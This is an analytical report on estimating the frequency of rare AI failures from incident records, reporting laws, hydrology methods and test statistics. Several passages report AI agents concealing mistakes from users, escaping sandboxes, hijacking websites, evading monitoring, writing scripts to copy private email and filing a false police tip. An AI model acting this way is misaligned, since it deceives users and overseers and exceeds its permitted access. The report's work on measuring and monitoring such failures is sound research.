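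Someone has to detect a failure before it can be recorded. Doctors might notice an illness, for example, while nobody finds the false maintenance log that led to it. Automated monitoring helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Severe failures are most likely to escape detection if the harm builds slowly or the system conceals what it did. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that some OpenAI models hid mistakes from users.

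The utility then has to attribute the illness to the agent, although a worn pipe would be an easier explanation. A failure that resembles an equipment fault or a human attack can therefore be left out of AI incident records. For example, the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found crude attempts to hack the website of Canada's national archives. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link them to the company.

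Even if the utility suspects the agent, investigators need a record of what the agent did. Sidhu and colleagues note that existing memory systems for agents may not support such an investigation. The evidence may also be spread among the utility, the software vendor, the cloud provider and the model's developer, none of which can see all of it. Failures that involve several companies' agents are therefore especially likely to leave incomplete records.

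Someone with evidence of an incident must also disclose it. The utility could face lawsuits, and its vendor could lose customers, so companies can have the strongest reasons to stay silent about the most damaging failures. Governments may withhold cases that bear on national security. According to NDTV, Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. If companies regularly leave out failures that resemble earlier ones, the public will learn which kinds of failure occur but not how often.

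Next, someone has to add the published report to a database. If the only account of the poisoned water is in a small newspaper in a language that few contributors read, it may never reach an editor. The Kosovo cases were overlooked in this way until Atherton went looking for them. Harms to remote communities and to people without the means to sue or attract journalists are also more likely to be missed at this stage, however severe they are.

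Finally, the event has to fit the database's definition. If an engineer had noticed the false log before anyone drank the water, the AI Incident Database could accept the case as a near-harm, and the OECD monitor could list it as a hazard, but a record limited to actual harm would omit it. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses. This is a serious loss for the rarest failures, because near misses may be the only evidence available before a disaster.

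The filters compound. As an invented example, suppose that a fatal robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a concealed failure by an agent has a 50% chance. The chances of passing all six are

0.9^6 ≈ 53% and 0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%.

If both failures were equally common, the database would contain about 34 robotaxi crashes for every concealed agent failure. The real percentages are unknown, but Mengesha and colleagues expect the same pattern. They say a harm is most likely to enter a database if it is sudden, dramatic, clearly caused by AI and suffered by English-speaking people who can make themselves heard.

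### Experts disagree about severity

A team that wants to test for the worst failures also has to decide which recorded incidents were worst. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents. They rated the severity of each for ten types of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. Both used the same written criteria and no outside information. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31.

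This statistic compares the reviewers' disagreement with what chance would produce, given how often each reviewer used each grade:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between grades, so a three-grade gap counts nine times as much as a one-grade gap. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. The conventional label for this level is "fair", which overstates how well they agreed.

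The pilot's 100 pairs came from only ten incidents, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Kappa can also be low when most ratings fall into one grade, which may have happened here because few incidents cause all ten types of harm. A larger study might find better agreement. MIT suggests several reasons for the disagreement, including incomplete incident reports and the amount of judgement the ratings require. More reviewers would help with differences in judgement but could not recover facts missing from the reports.

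Weak agreement on severity grades is a particular problem for a severity curve, which plots the share of incidents that reach or exceed each grade, because the upper end of the curve depends on very few cases. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 incidents truly belong in the top grade. If a reviewer wrongly demotes three of them and wrongly promotes 2% of the other 990, the top grade will contain about 27 incidents, of which about 20 do not belong there. The curve would make top-grade incidents look nearly three times as common as they are. Hydrologists' curves of river flow also contain measurement errors, but flow has a unit and severity grades do not. Grade 4 does not mean twice as severe as grade 2, so extending the curve beyond the highest grade has no clear meaning.

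Using language models as raters does not remove the difficulty. In the pilot, several models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had originally agreed with each other, but the reviewers' original agreement was low. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest models in the study, gave the same classification in repeated runs 94% of the time on average, but this consistency does not show that its classifications were correct. MIT also notes that language models sometimes cluster their ratings in a narrow range. If they avoid the top grades, the curve will understate severe incidents, so the error could go in either direction.

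Near misses also tend to score low when reviewers rate actual harm. The OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email but never ran them would presumably rank below a minor scam, even though testers have more to learn from it. A team could rate what would have happened if one safeguard had failed, but reviewers may also disagree about that. Counting deaths, money lost or computer systems entered is more reliable where those figures exist. The team can also check whether a second reviewer's ratings would change its choice of tests. If they would, the severity ranking is too unreliable to settle the scope by itself.

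### What developers hold

Developers have records that outsiders cannot see. In *Scoop*, a September Axios report based on unnamed sources, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had reportedly escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. The sources expected the total to grow.

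Even the low end of that estimate, 10,000, is almost seven times the AI Incident Database's total in May, but the two figures count different things. Many of the episodes in the estimate took place in internal tests, including some in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The estimate also includes failed attempts, and most episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. By contrast, the AI Incident Database records the Hugging Face breach, which involved hundreds of agents, as a single incident, number 1604. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem when repeated failures of one model should count as one incident or many.

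Developers can also know how many runs they made, which public databases don't record. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, which the company had designed so that the model could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills's sources, so a large number of episodes doesn't necessarily mean that the behaviour is common. Runs in which nothing went wrong are also useful to testers, because they show which conditions the model handled safely.

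When companies publish their own incident reports, outsiders see only the cases the companies select. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. NDTV reports that the company described the six as an initial set that did not show how often misalignment occurs or cover the full range of severity. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and investigators then decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no timetable for complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety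 review.

This arrangement could delay the reports that testers most need, because severe failures are more likely than trivial ones to require a long investigation. There are good reasons to investigate before publishing, especially if a security flaw is still open. But the disclosures in any given month will tend to cover recent minor cases and older serious ones. Delays can be long even without serious harm. The Associated Press reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026, and the company disclosed it 12 weeks later, on 9 October. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police.

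### New duties to report

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some companies to report incidents to public authorities. The EU's AI Act covers providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, as well as providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Its definition of a serious incident excludes near misses and requires actual harm, such as death, serious injury, serious property damage or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For high-risk systems, Sidhu and colleagues give reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

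California's SB 53 applies to a handful of developers of the most capable models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach apparently would not qualify as loss of control, since nobody reported an injury. It might qualify as deception, depending on the details of what the agents did.

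New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Legislators replaced that threshold with California's definition, so New York will also receive reports about some much less severe failures.

These laws will inform governments more than the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires public disclosure, and that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports its various authorities receive. They think current and forthcoming rules are unlikely to add much to the public record. A government testing institute might be able to use the confidential reports if the authorities shared them, but an independent tester would still depend largely on journalists and voluntary disclosures.

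TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report, states that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force also told AI companies on 10 October 2026 to report agents going out of control to federal authorities immediately or face consequences. It is unclear whether this demand is legally binding. If companies comply, their reports could cover near misses that the state laws leave out, but they would again go to officials.

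### What testers can infer from the record

A single well-documented incident can show that a failure is possible, even if the collection it comes from is biased. But many titles in the AI Incident Database contain "reportedly" or "allegedly", so testers need to read the underlying sources before treating an entry as proof.

Reconstructing how an AI failure happened requires detailed records. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for agent incidents that looks for causes in the system's training, its environment (such as the tools it could use), and its reasoning errors (such as misreading a request). Investigators need activity logs to apply this method properly, and news articles rarely include them. A developer's technical report is usually a better basis for building a test than a news article, even though the developer has an interest in how the incident is portrayed.

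Testers cannot calculate a failure rate from the number of entries, even if they know the exposure, because that number also depends on how readily people report failures. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that about 4 million American conversations that year involved such a response. They assumed that OpenAI's published figures also apply to other companies' chatbots, but even if their estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would still lack nearly all the cases.

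A bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out of a trend. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods, provided that the method of measurement stays fixed. That condition almost certainly fails for agent incidents in 2026. After the July breach, journalists and outside researchers searched for similar cases, OpenAI adopted a disclosure policy, and federal officials demanded reports. These changes would have raised the number of known cases even if agents had behaved the same as before.

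How much a team can learn from finding no records of a failure depends on the type of failure. In the invented example above, a concealed agent failure had a 1.6% chance of reaching the database, so if forty occurred, there would still be a 53% chance that the database contained none of them. A robotaxi crash had a 53% chance of reaching it, so if five occurred, the chance of finding none would be only about 2%. A team could therefore take some comfort from finding no fatal crashes of a given kind in a country where regulators investigate them, but almost none from finding no agents that had successfully hidden what they did.

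## How can the frequency of a rare failure be estimated from a short and changing record?

Finding no record of a failure does not show that it never happens, but it does limit how often the failure could plausibly be happening. Suppose a failure occurs at a constant average rate of λ times a month, and one occurrence does not make another more or less likely. The probability of an event-free spell of n months is then e^(−λn), where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely such a spell becomes. Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would have produced the spell less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they keep is the one that solves

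e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a failure's rate at about 3/n a month after n months without one. The same rule works for hours of agent work, miles of driving or test runs. For a failure absent from 60 months of records, the bound is 3/60, or 0.05 a month. At that rate, the chance of at least one occurrence in the next 12 months is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%.

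The 45% is an upper bound rather than a forecast, and the true rate could be far lower, or zero. To get a best estimate from a record with no events, a team has to start with an assumption about how likely different rates are. If it treats all rates as equally likely, the estimated chance of an event next year is 17%. A common alternative that favours low rates gives 9%. Both estimates use the same 60 months of data, so the difference comes entirely from the starting assumption.

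The rule also assumes that every occurrence would have been recorded. In the invented example of the concealed agent failure, only 1.6% were. Sixty months of such a record provide less information than one month of a complete one, and the upper bound rises from 0.05 to 3.2 occurrences a month.

### Letting old evidence lose weight

A constant failure rate is hard to defend for AI systems. Sixty months of records ending in October 2026 would begin in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, when almost nobody was running AI agents. Those early months provide little evidence about how often the agents a team is testing now will fail.

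One simple remedy is to count old months for less. Suppose the latest month has a weight of 1 and the weight halves every six months. The 60 months then add up to

(1 − 0.5^10) ÷ (1 − 0.5^(1/6)) ≈ 9.2 months of evidence.

Dividing 3 by 9.2 gives a bound of 0.33 a month, and at that rate an event next year is 98% likely. The result depends heavily on how fast the weights fall.

| Weight halves every | Months of evidence left | 95% upper bound, per month | Chance of an event next year at that rate |
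|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 0.05 | 45% |
| 24 months | 28.9 | 0.10 | 71% |
| 12 months | 17.3 | 0.17 | 88% |
| 6 months | 9.2 | 0.33 | 98% |

The bound rises across these rows only because the team trusts less of its evidence, not because anything alarming has happened. The 98% means that the record can no longer rule out a high rate. With a six-month half-life, even a century without an event would count as only 9.2 months of evidence. A team that discounts its evidence this steeply can't lower the bound by waiting, so it needs other evidence.

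No formula gives the right half-life. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how insurers could cover AI agents, notes that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. It concludes that actuarial models, which extrapolate from past losses, will always lag behind the technology. But the doubling time measures capability, and failure rates may change faster, more slowly or hardly at all. For example, a failure that depends on how companies configure their servers could stay equally likely through several generations of models.

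Discounting makes sense for quiet months, but a team should be careful about applying it to incidents. In the calculation above, a severe failure from five years ago would have a weight of about 0.001 and would barely affect the estimated rate. The incident still shows that the failure is possible, so the team has good reason to keep it in the scope of testing unless something has since removed the conditions behind it.

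### When the record holds only a few events

One or two events help in estimating a failure's frequency less than they might seem to. *Hydrologic Risk*, a pamphlet on how the US Army Corps of Engineers estimates the probability of floods, illustrates this with a die. Corps engineers rolled the die thousands of times and kept a running estimate of the chance of a six. In the first 50 or so rolls, a short run of sixes pushed the estimate up to 0.23. It took about 500 rolls to settle near the true value of 0.167. Flood engineers typically had 30 years of data or less, which is equivalent to 30 rolls at most.

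The pamphlet warns that two large floods in 30 years may turn out to be the only two in 300 years. At that rate, any one gauge has about a 2% chance of recording two in a 30-year period. But a country with thousands of gauges will have dozens of such cases, and those are the ones that attract attention. Similarly, a team that picks failures to test because they have occurred twice recently will include some rare ones that recurred by chance.

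More data reduce this instability but don't remove it. For the Dan River, the Corps had the highest flow of each year from 1935 to 1982. Including the last of those 48 years raised its estimate of the 1% flood by 3%, from 69,600 to 71,700 cubic feet per second. The change is much larger for a rare AI failure, where one event in 60 months, rather than none, raises the upper bound from 0.05 to 0.08 a month, an increase of nearly 60%.

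In another experiment, the engineers pretended not to know how many faces the die had and counted the different ones that came up. They had seen six by the sixteenth roll, and further rolls added none. According to the pamphlet, a seventh face could still appear after 100 rolls. If none had appeared by then, the rule of three would put the chance of one below 3% per roll. The frequency of an unprecedented failure is harder to estimate, because a tester has to think of the failure before checking whether the record contains it.

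### How hydrologists stretch a short record

Since 2018, US federal agencies have estimated flood frequency from river gauges under a guideline called Bulletin 17C. Analysts take the largest flow of each year and fit a curve, the log-Pearson type III distribution, that relates the size of a flow to its annual probability. They estimate the curve's three parameters from the average, spread and skew of the logarithms of the flows. Skew, a measure of lopsidedness, strongly affects the curve's estimates for rare floods but is hard to estimate well from a few decades of data.

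Analysts therefore pool data across sites. They combine a gauge's own skew with a regional value derived from many gauges, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Rainfall studies pool data more aggressively. Some states have combined records from rain gauges to estimate storms with annual probabilities from 1 in 5,000 in Montana to 1 in a million in Colorado and New Mexico. The National Academies caution that such studies rest on strong assumptions about how uniform extreme rainfall is across a region.

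A tester could pool AI models in the same way. Ten models that have each run for six months without a certain failure provide 60 model-months, which brings the bound back to 0.05 a month. This works only if the ten have similar failure rates. If one of them fails 0.3 times a month, it still has about a 17% chance of running for six months without a failure, and the pooled bound would then be six times too low for that model.

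Some evidence suggests that models do differ this much. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied widely, although the models were similar in age and capability, and the differences seemed to come largely from the companies' safeguards. Models can also be too closely related to count as independent evidence. More than 80% of business deployments depend on three providers, so a hundred products may share one underlying model, just as ten gauges in one valley may all record the same storm. Treating those products as independent would make the bound too low.

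### Floods from before the gauge

Bulletin 17C lets analysts extend a river gauge's record with incomplete evidence of earlier floods, such as people's memories or newspaper reports. Suppose a gauge was installed in 1970, but the town's newspaper began in 1870 and would have reported any flood that covered the main bridge. It reported only one, in 1913. The analyst can then add a hundred years to the record, with one year in which a flood covered the bridge and 99 in which the highest water stayed below it. The method, called the expected moments algorithm, accepts a range for each year where an exact flow is missing.

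Geologists can extend a flood record much further back, commonly to a thousand years and sometimes to ten thousand, by studying traces of prehistoric floods, or paleofloods. Large floods leave sediment on high ledges, and an undisturbed terrace is evidence that no flood has covered it since it formed. By the rule of three, a terrace that has stayed dry for 3,000 years implies an annual chance of flooding below about 1 in 1,000, if the climate and the channel have not changed much. Engineers used such evidence when deciding to add spillway capacity at Folsom Dam in California.

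Near misses can extend AI's short record of harm, much as sediment from old floods extends a river's record. Suppose a company finds 40 cases in a year of AI agents writing scripts to copy private email, none of which ran. If each case had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in a leak, the company should expect 0.4 leaks a year. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, it should expect 0.04. A hydrologist can calculate a flood's flow from the height of the sediment and the shape of the channel, but nobody has measured how often the last safeguard fails against such a script. The company can therefore estimate the rate of attempts, but the rate of harm remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

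Old activity logs are a closer counterpart to sediment. A developer can search them for behaviour that nobody was looking for at the time, as OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly doing in September. The search can reach back only to when the logs begin, and it can find only behaviour that left a trace. The newspaper in the example is useful because the analyst knows which floods it would have reported. Similarly, a developer needs to know which events its search would find before it can treat a month without a finding as a month without an event. It could test this by planting known examples in the logs and counting how many the search recovers.

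### Borrowing other people's storms

Transposition shows how severe a flood could be if a recorded storm struck elsewhere, but it does not by itself show how often such a flood would occur. The National Academies note that the storm catalogue lacks the systematic observations over time needed to estimate frequency, because investigators surveyed great storms only after they happened.

Hydrologists can estimate how often a basin will flood from the number of severe storms in the surrounding region over a known period and the chance that one of those storms would flood the basin. For example, if a region had ten severe storms in a century, and a storm placed at random within the region would flood the basin one time in twenty, the annual chance of a flood is 10/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 200. In practice, they use a computer to place the storms at random thousands of times.

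For AI, the borrowed records would be incidents at other developers. If 20 companies each ran comparable hacking tests for a year and agents broke out at one of them, the borrowed rate would be 1 in 20 per company per year. But companies rarely publish how many such tests they run or how well they isolate them, so the number of comparable companies is usually unknown. News of an incident also changes the risk elsewhere, whereas a storm over one valley gives the next valley no chance to repair its defences before an identical storm arrives. After the Hugging Face breach, any developer could check its own package proxy for a similar flaw, and the borrowed rate would be too high for those that did.

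### The argument over stationarity

These methods mostly assume that the past and the future follow the same distribution, which hydrologists call stationarity. In 2008 a group of hydrologists and climate scientists argued in the journal *Science* that this assumption no longer holds. They said planners should stop treating past river flows as a fair sample of future ones because a warming atmosphere holds more water.

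Other hydrologists objected on statistical grounds. Rivers go through wet and dry spells that last for decades, and such a spell can look like a trend in a 50-year record. A model with a changing rate also has more parameters to estimate from the same few floods. If the trend is partly due to chance, extrapolating it could give a worse estimate than ignoring it. The critics generally accepted that the climate was changing, but they doubted that a short flow record could show how much the change had affected floods at a particular place. They wanted a physical explanation before anyone projected a trend forward.

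Practice falls between these two approaches. Bulletin 17C assumes stationarity by default, but allows analysts to use time-varying parameters when there is enough scientific evidence to quantify a change. The World Meteorological Organization's definition of probable maximum precipitation does not account for long-term climate trends. The National Academies report that Colorado multiplies its estimates by 1.07 to account for the extra moisture expected between 2020 and 2070. The 7% increase comes from the physics of warmer air, so engineers do not have to estimate it from a noisy rainfall record.

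Hydrologists can also let the rate depend on a covariate, a measurable quantity that changes along with the risk, such as temperature or the share of a basin covered by concrete. For AI the obvious covariate is hours of use, since the number of failures can grow while the rate per hour stays the same.

An event-free record is also less reassuring when use is growing. If use doubles every year for five years, the yearly amounts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, or 31 in total, and the next year brings 32. If no failure occurred in the first 31 units, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/31 failures per unit. Up to about three failures would therefore be plausible in the next year, even if the systems have become no more dangerous. Counting the record as 60 calendar months hides this because the early months contained so little use.

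For AI, the underlying process clearly changes, since developers replace the models every few months. But the critics' objection still applies, because there are few years of data from which to estimate the change and no equivalent of the physics of warm air to predict how a new model's failure rate will differ from the old one's.

### What happened with driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best available check on these ideas because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles.

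Monthly incident counts in the database barely tracked the number of collision reports the state received. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the monthly numbers was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Some of the mismatch arises because the database also includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas with a human supervising. Still, using the database to judge which months were dangerous in California would have been little better than guessing.

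In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the database's incident measure rose over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of press coverage, although it was small enough to be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 incidents and autonomous vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The count was flat while the rate per mile fell, and they suggest that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, accounts for the incidents. The decline in the rate is plausible, but its p-value is 0.27, so random variation alone would produce a trend at least this strong about a quarter of the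 time. The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

Their evidence that incidents are becoming more severe is limited. They gave each incident between 1 and 50 points based on its severity grade. From 2014 to 2025, the number of incidents showed no significant trend (p = 0.78). Total severity points rose, but the trend narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.08). They read this as a hint that incidents may be getting worse even if they are not getting more common.

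The grades came from a field meant to record impact on national security, and they fit road accidents badly. None of the 75 incidents received the top grade, although the record includes fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. Only three received the second-highest grade, and one of those was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

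The finding that the count stayed flat is also doubtful. In a different regression on the same monthly counts, incidents rose by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues say that the two analyses are not directly comparable. A rough check using the variance they report favours the second result, since the slope they call insignificant would be well outside the range expected from chance. If the count was rising, there is less reason to think that individual incidents became more severe.

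### Forecasting the number of incidents

In January 2026 a hackathon team forecast that the number of incidents the AI Incident Database records each year would grow 6- to 11-fold by 2030, or 43% to 62% a year. The team fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts in which the expected number is multiplied by a constant factor each year. They let the factor change in 2021, when the counts began to climb, and gave recent years more weight. They ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range.

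The team also backtested the method by training the model on earlier years, forecasting 2022 to 2024 and comparing the results with a simple baseline that extended the recent average. The model did not beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. This shows that an accelerating model is useful when growth accelerates. The team then used the errors from those years to set the width of its forecast range, so the backtest can't also confirm that the range is wide enough. Three years would be too few to check this anyway, because a 90% range should miss about one year in ten.

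The team stresses that the forecast concerns recorded incidents. One person had compiled about half of the reports, so the total for 2030 could depend on whether that person continues. The model also assumes that growth won't level off and that no new policy will change it. These assumptions are tolerable for planning how many editors the database will need, but a tester can learn very little from the forecast about whether a particular failure is becoming more likely.

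Forecasts of a single type of incident are no more certain. Abraham and colleagues applied three standard methods to the database's deepfake incidents and got forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. The 95% ranges of the lowest and highest forecasts, 0 to 6 and 12 to 21, do not overlap. The methods used the same history but different assumptions about whether the recent surge was a peak, a new plateau or the start of further growth.

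Deepfakes have no measure of exposure comparable to miles driven, so the researchers estimated it from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the "stars", or bookmarks, on eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every 24 months. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period they examined. After adjustment for the growing number of stars and for media attention, the estimated risk was close to its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or the exposure estimate had just grown faster than the number of incidents. Stars are a rough measure of use, because someone can star a tool without making a deepfake and one user can make thousands.

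### Incidents per unit of AI use

Trout and colleagues attempted a similar calculation for the most capable AI systems in general, looking for an equivalent of road deaths per mile. They built an incident index from AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about banned accounts and harmful content. They also built a usage index from the number of users, messages, computation and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the two years.

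The result did not depend on any one source. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two sources each time, and it fell all but once. But leaving out sources can't correct a bias that most of them share. If volunteers and courts can handle only so many cases, recorded incidents will grow more slowly than use whether or not the systems improve. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting heavily affects the database figures. Many of the company figures are biased in the other direction, because they count misuse that was caught and so rise as detection improves.

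The two sides of the ratio match most closely when both come from OpenAI. From 2024 to 2025, its count of moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold and its daily messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%, whereas the full index fell by more than half in an average year. One year of data from one company can't settle which figure is more accurate, but the difference suggests that much of the 80% fall may come from dividing one kind of data by another.

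A changing mix of uses can also make the overall failure rate fall while one use becomes more dangerous. In an invented example, chatbots fail 0.1 times and agents 5 times per million sessions. In the first year there are 100 million chatbot sessions and 10 million agent sessions, which produce 60 failures, or 0.55 per million. In the second year chatbot sessions grow tenfold, agent sessions double, and agents become twice as likely to fail per session. There are now 300 failures in 1,020 million sessions, or 0.29 per million, so the overall rate has almost halved. Since consumer products dominate the usage index, someone testing agents can't rely on the index's direction.

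Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that the data, with only three yearly points, are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The lead author works for the company that built the index, which also underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in whether those risks are insurable.

They also see signs that the worst losses are growing. Their examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company claimed that false statements in Google's AI search had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. This may well be because agents now do more consequential work, but the worst case also tends to get worse simply because there are more cases. The incident index was 3.8 times higher in 2025 than in 2023. Even if the distribution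 of severity were the same in both years, there would be a 79% chance that the most severe incident across the two years occurred in 2025. To show that each incident is now more likely to be severe, researchers would need to compare the share of incidents above a fixed loss, such as $10 million, with enough cases in each year to detect a difference.

### Why a count can't separate the causes

The number of recorded incidents is the product of at least four quantities: how much people use the systems, how often the systems attempt something harmful, how often those attempts get past the safeguards, and how often somebody reports the result. More capable models mainly affect how often systems attempt something harmful. They can attempt things that earlier models could not, but they may also make fewer mistakes. The invented figures below show five different ways the count could double from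 20 to 40.

| What changed | Agent hours (millions) | Harmful attempts per million hours | Share that get past safeguards | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| More use | 20 | 100 | 20% | 10% | 40 |
| More capable agents | 10 | 200 | 20% | 10% | 40 |
| Weaker safeguards | 10 | 100 | 40% | 10% | 40 |
| More reporting | 10 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 40 |
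| Much more use, better safeguards | 40 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 40 |

These cases all produce the same data in the last column, so no statistical method can tell them apart using that column alone. They call for different responses, however. If reporting has doubled, the agents may need no new tests. If attempts have doubled, the team should find out what the agents are now trying to do. In the last row, the risk per hour of use has halved, but the public suffers twice as many incidents.

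The factors are also linked. A more capable agent attracts more customers, who give it riskier tasks. A serious failure leads to tighter safeguards and closer attention from journalists. Even accurate figures for hours of use would separate only the first column from the rest.

Human knowledge can partly make up for a limited record. Abraham and colleagues argue that a panel of experts who read the reports can do better than a model that only counts them. From the database alone, they dated Cruise's expansion in California to June 2022 and its withdrawal to October 2023. These dates help identify when exposure changed, but they already knew the industry's history, and the example did not produce a failure rate.

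Each of the other factors needs its own measurement. A mandatory register, like California's for driverless cars, can show what share of cases becomes public. Developers' logs can show how many harmful attempts their safeguards stopped, if monitoring detected those attempts. Testers can switch off some safeguards to see what agents attempt without them, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in July.

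Repeating the same tests on each new model keeps changes in use and reporting from affecting the comparison. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use such test results when setting prices, as a partial substitute for the loss history they lack. If a model completes 1,000 independent runs without the failure, then by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3% per run under those conditions.

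## How far can test results be extrapolated to failures nobody has observed?

At a billion prompts a day, the 0.3% bound from 1,000 clean runs would still allow three million failures daily. Testers can learn more from each run by measuring how close the system came to failing, instead of running billions of tests. Hydrologists similarly use river heights, including those from years without a flood, to estimate floods larger than any they have measured.

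### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that if the maximum of a growing sample settles into a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families, whatever the individual measurements look like. This is similar to the better-known rule that averages of many measurements tend to follow a bell curve.

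The families differ in how fast the maximum grows as the period gets longer. Suppose a river exceeds 5 metres once in 10 years on average and 7 metres once in 100 years. In the Gumbel family, each tenfold increase in time adds about the same height, so the 1,000-year level is about 9 metres. In the heavy-tailed family the steps get larger, and in the third they shrink as the level approaches a ceiling.

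To draw such a line, hydrologists first give each recorded flood a probability, called its plotting position. A common rule gives the i-th largest of M yearly floods an annual exceedance probability of i/(M + 1). The largest flood in the Dan River's 48-year record would get 1/49, or a return period of 49 years. The rule is right on average, but it can be far off for any one flood. The true return period of the largest flood in 48 years has a 90% chance of lying between about 17 and 940 years. An engineer who extends a line through the highest few points therefore relies on the points whose positions are least certain.

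### A score for how close each query comes

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, adapted this approach to language models. They measure closeness to failure by the elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to a given query shows a specified bad behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. A tester who sends that request once will probably record a pass, even though its elicitation probability is about 1%.

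Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because they can't exceed 100%. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p into an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6.

They assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of S, the share of queries scoring above ψ, follows a straight line:

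log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Because a is negative, this score rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold, like the water level in the Gumbel family.

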